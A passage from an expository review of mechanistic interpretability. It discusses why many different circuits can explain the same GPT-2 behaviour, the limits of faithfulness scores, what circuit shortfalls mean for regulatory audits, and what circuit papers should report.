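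This circuit probably gets the right answer by counting names, using a head that opposes that answer in the full model. Zero ablation removes the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it attends equally to every word. It then lowers the logit of each name it finds. The repeated name appears twice, so its logit should fall about twice as much, leaving the other name with the higher logit.

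A stricter loss makes the circuits more alike. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with a loss that only rewarded the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6%. When the loss instead rewarded matching the full model's whole output, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Part of the variety therefore comes from a loss that constrains the circuits too little.

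Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why many circuits should exist. Let E be the number of edges, s the number a circuit keeps, and D the number of outputs we measure across all test prompts. Assume that each edge changes any output by at most B, that these changes add up, and that we ignore differences smaller than δ. Two circuits must then have nearly the same effect if

(number of ways to choose s edges from E) > (2sB/δ + 1)^D

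up to rounding. For 1,000-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, the left side has more than 1,900 digits. If we can distinguish 100 levels of each output, the inequality holds for up to about 960 outputs. But this only shows that two circuits match each other, and both could be bad at the task. The proof assumes that they also match the full model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that their copying circuits for common words and for rare words carry out the same computation, even though the circuits have different edges. The edges specific to one group of words also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their tests can also detect real differences. In small transformers that used separate parts for two rules, the circuits differed in both edges and behaviour.

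Circuits with different edges therefore don't always use different mechanisms. The copying circuits look like several incomplete samples of one mechanism, while the three-edge IOI circuit probably works differently from the full model. Either way, it is safer to say "a circuit" than "the circuit", unless we mean a particular published one.

Requiring completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness does not guarantee a unique circuit either. In the toy model from Niels and Iván, two constant nodes cancel and a third node does the task. The circuit with all three nodes and the circuit with only the third both meet all three criteria.

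### Incomplete accounts and wrong ones

An incomplete circuit can still be a useful account if it makes testable predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a pragmatic version of this view, in which an explanation is a simplified model of the network and researchers judge it by how well it answers the questions they care about. Chen and colleagues also maintain that the circuits they found are meaningful, even though each is only one of many.

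Earlier results support this. Researchers found missing parts of the published greater-than and IOI circuits by studying prompts where those circuits failed to match the model.

Critics worry more about small circuits that score well than about those that score poorly. Lin and Liu (2026) summarise the objection in *Position* as "Validation is not identification". A faithfulness score measures what happened in an experiment, but a causal claim also needs assumptions. They list three for patching experiments: the circuit includes all the causal paths, patching does not activate dormant paths, and the task score measures the behaviour of interest.

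Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and judged that five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions it needs. Three others partly did the same. They chose the papers by hand, so these figures don't show how common the practice is.

Incomplete circuits and wrong circuits can get similar faithfulness scores. A researcher who saw that the three-edge IOI circuit scored 86.7% might look for parts to explain the remaining 13%, even though the circuit probably does the task differently from the model. Removing the negative head from the full model could reveal this. If the circuit were right, the model should get worse at IOI. But the head normally lowers the right name's logit, so removing it should help unless other heads compensate. A partial account that passes several such tests is better supported than one that looks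 complete but has been tested only for faithfulness.

### What a shortfall means for an audit

These problems matter more when someone relies on a circuit to judge whether a system is safe or lawful. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly correct. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue that people who use AI in medicine and other high-stakes areas cannot rely on such findings without a standard way to check them.

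Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, and 7,561 of these combinations produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

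The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement, given for 41% of the circuits, described a large circuit in the early layers, while the next, given for 28%, described a small one in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a company file such a statement only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it, for example 80% or 95%.

The 73% overstates the disagreement between good circuits. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were correct about half the time, no better than guessing. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. A 27% disagreement rate is still high for a legal document, but the study covers only one small model and one task.

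A shortfall limits some conclusions of an audit more than others. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode, and a circuit that recovers 90% of the model's performance includes a path from the postcode. If changing the value on that path in the full model changes the decision, the model can use the postcode. The missing 10% doesn't affect that conclusion. But if the circuit contains no such path, the auditor can't conclude that the model ignores the postcode, because the path may be in the part that the circuit leaves out. Even a circuit with no average shortfall doesn't show that the model ignores the postcode, since the model may use it only for a few applicants.

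### What a circuit paper should report

Several of these works propose standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for comparisons with randomised networks, measures of uncertainty and a list of explanations that remain possible. *MechRL* checks whether a circuit contains the parts that earlier studies found, whether the model needs it, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. Lin and Liu want authors to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. Lan and colleagues caution against treating any checklist as proof of quality. Together with the evidence on ablation and rare inputs, these proposals suggest that a paper should report:

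- the task scores of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, as well as the normalised faithfulness
- the ablation method, including whether it applies to nodes, edges or single positions, and the results with at least one other kind of replacement value
- results on new prompts, with the spread, the worst cases, and separate figures for the model's right and wrong answers
- the scores of random circuits of the same size, and of circuits that the same search finds in a network with random weights
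- the effect of ablating the circuit in the full model, with and without any known backups
- how much the circuit changes with different prompts, random starts and search settings
- which claim the authors are making, what it assumes, and at least one prediction about the full model that could have turned out wrong
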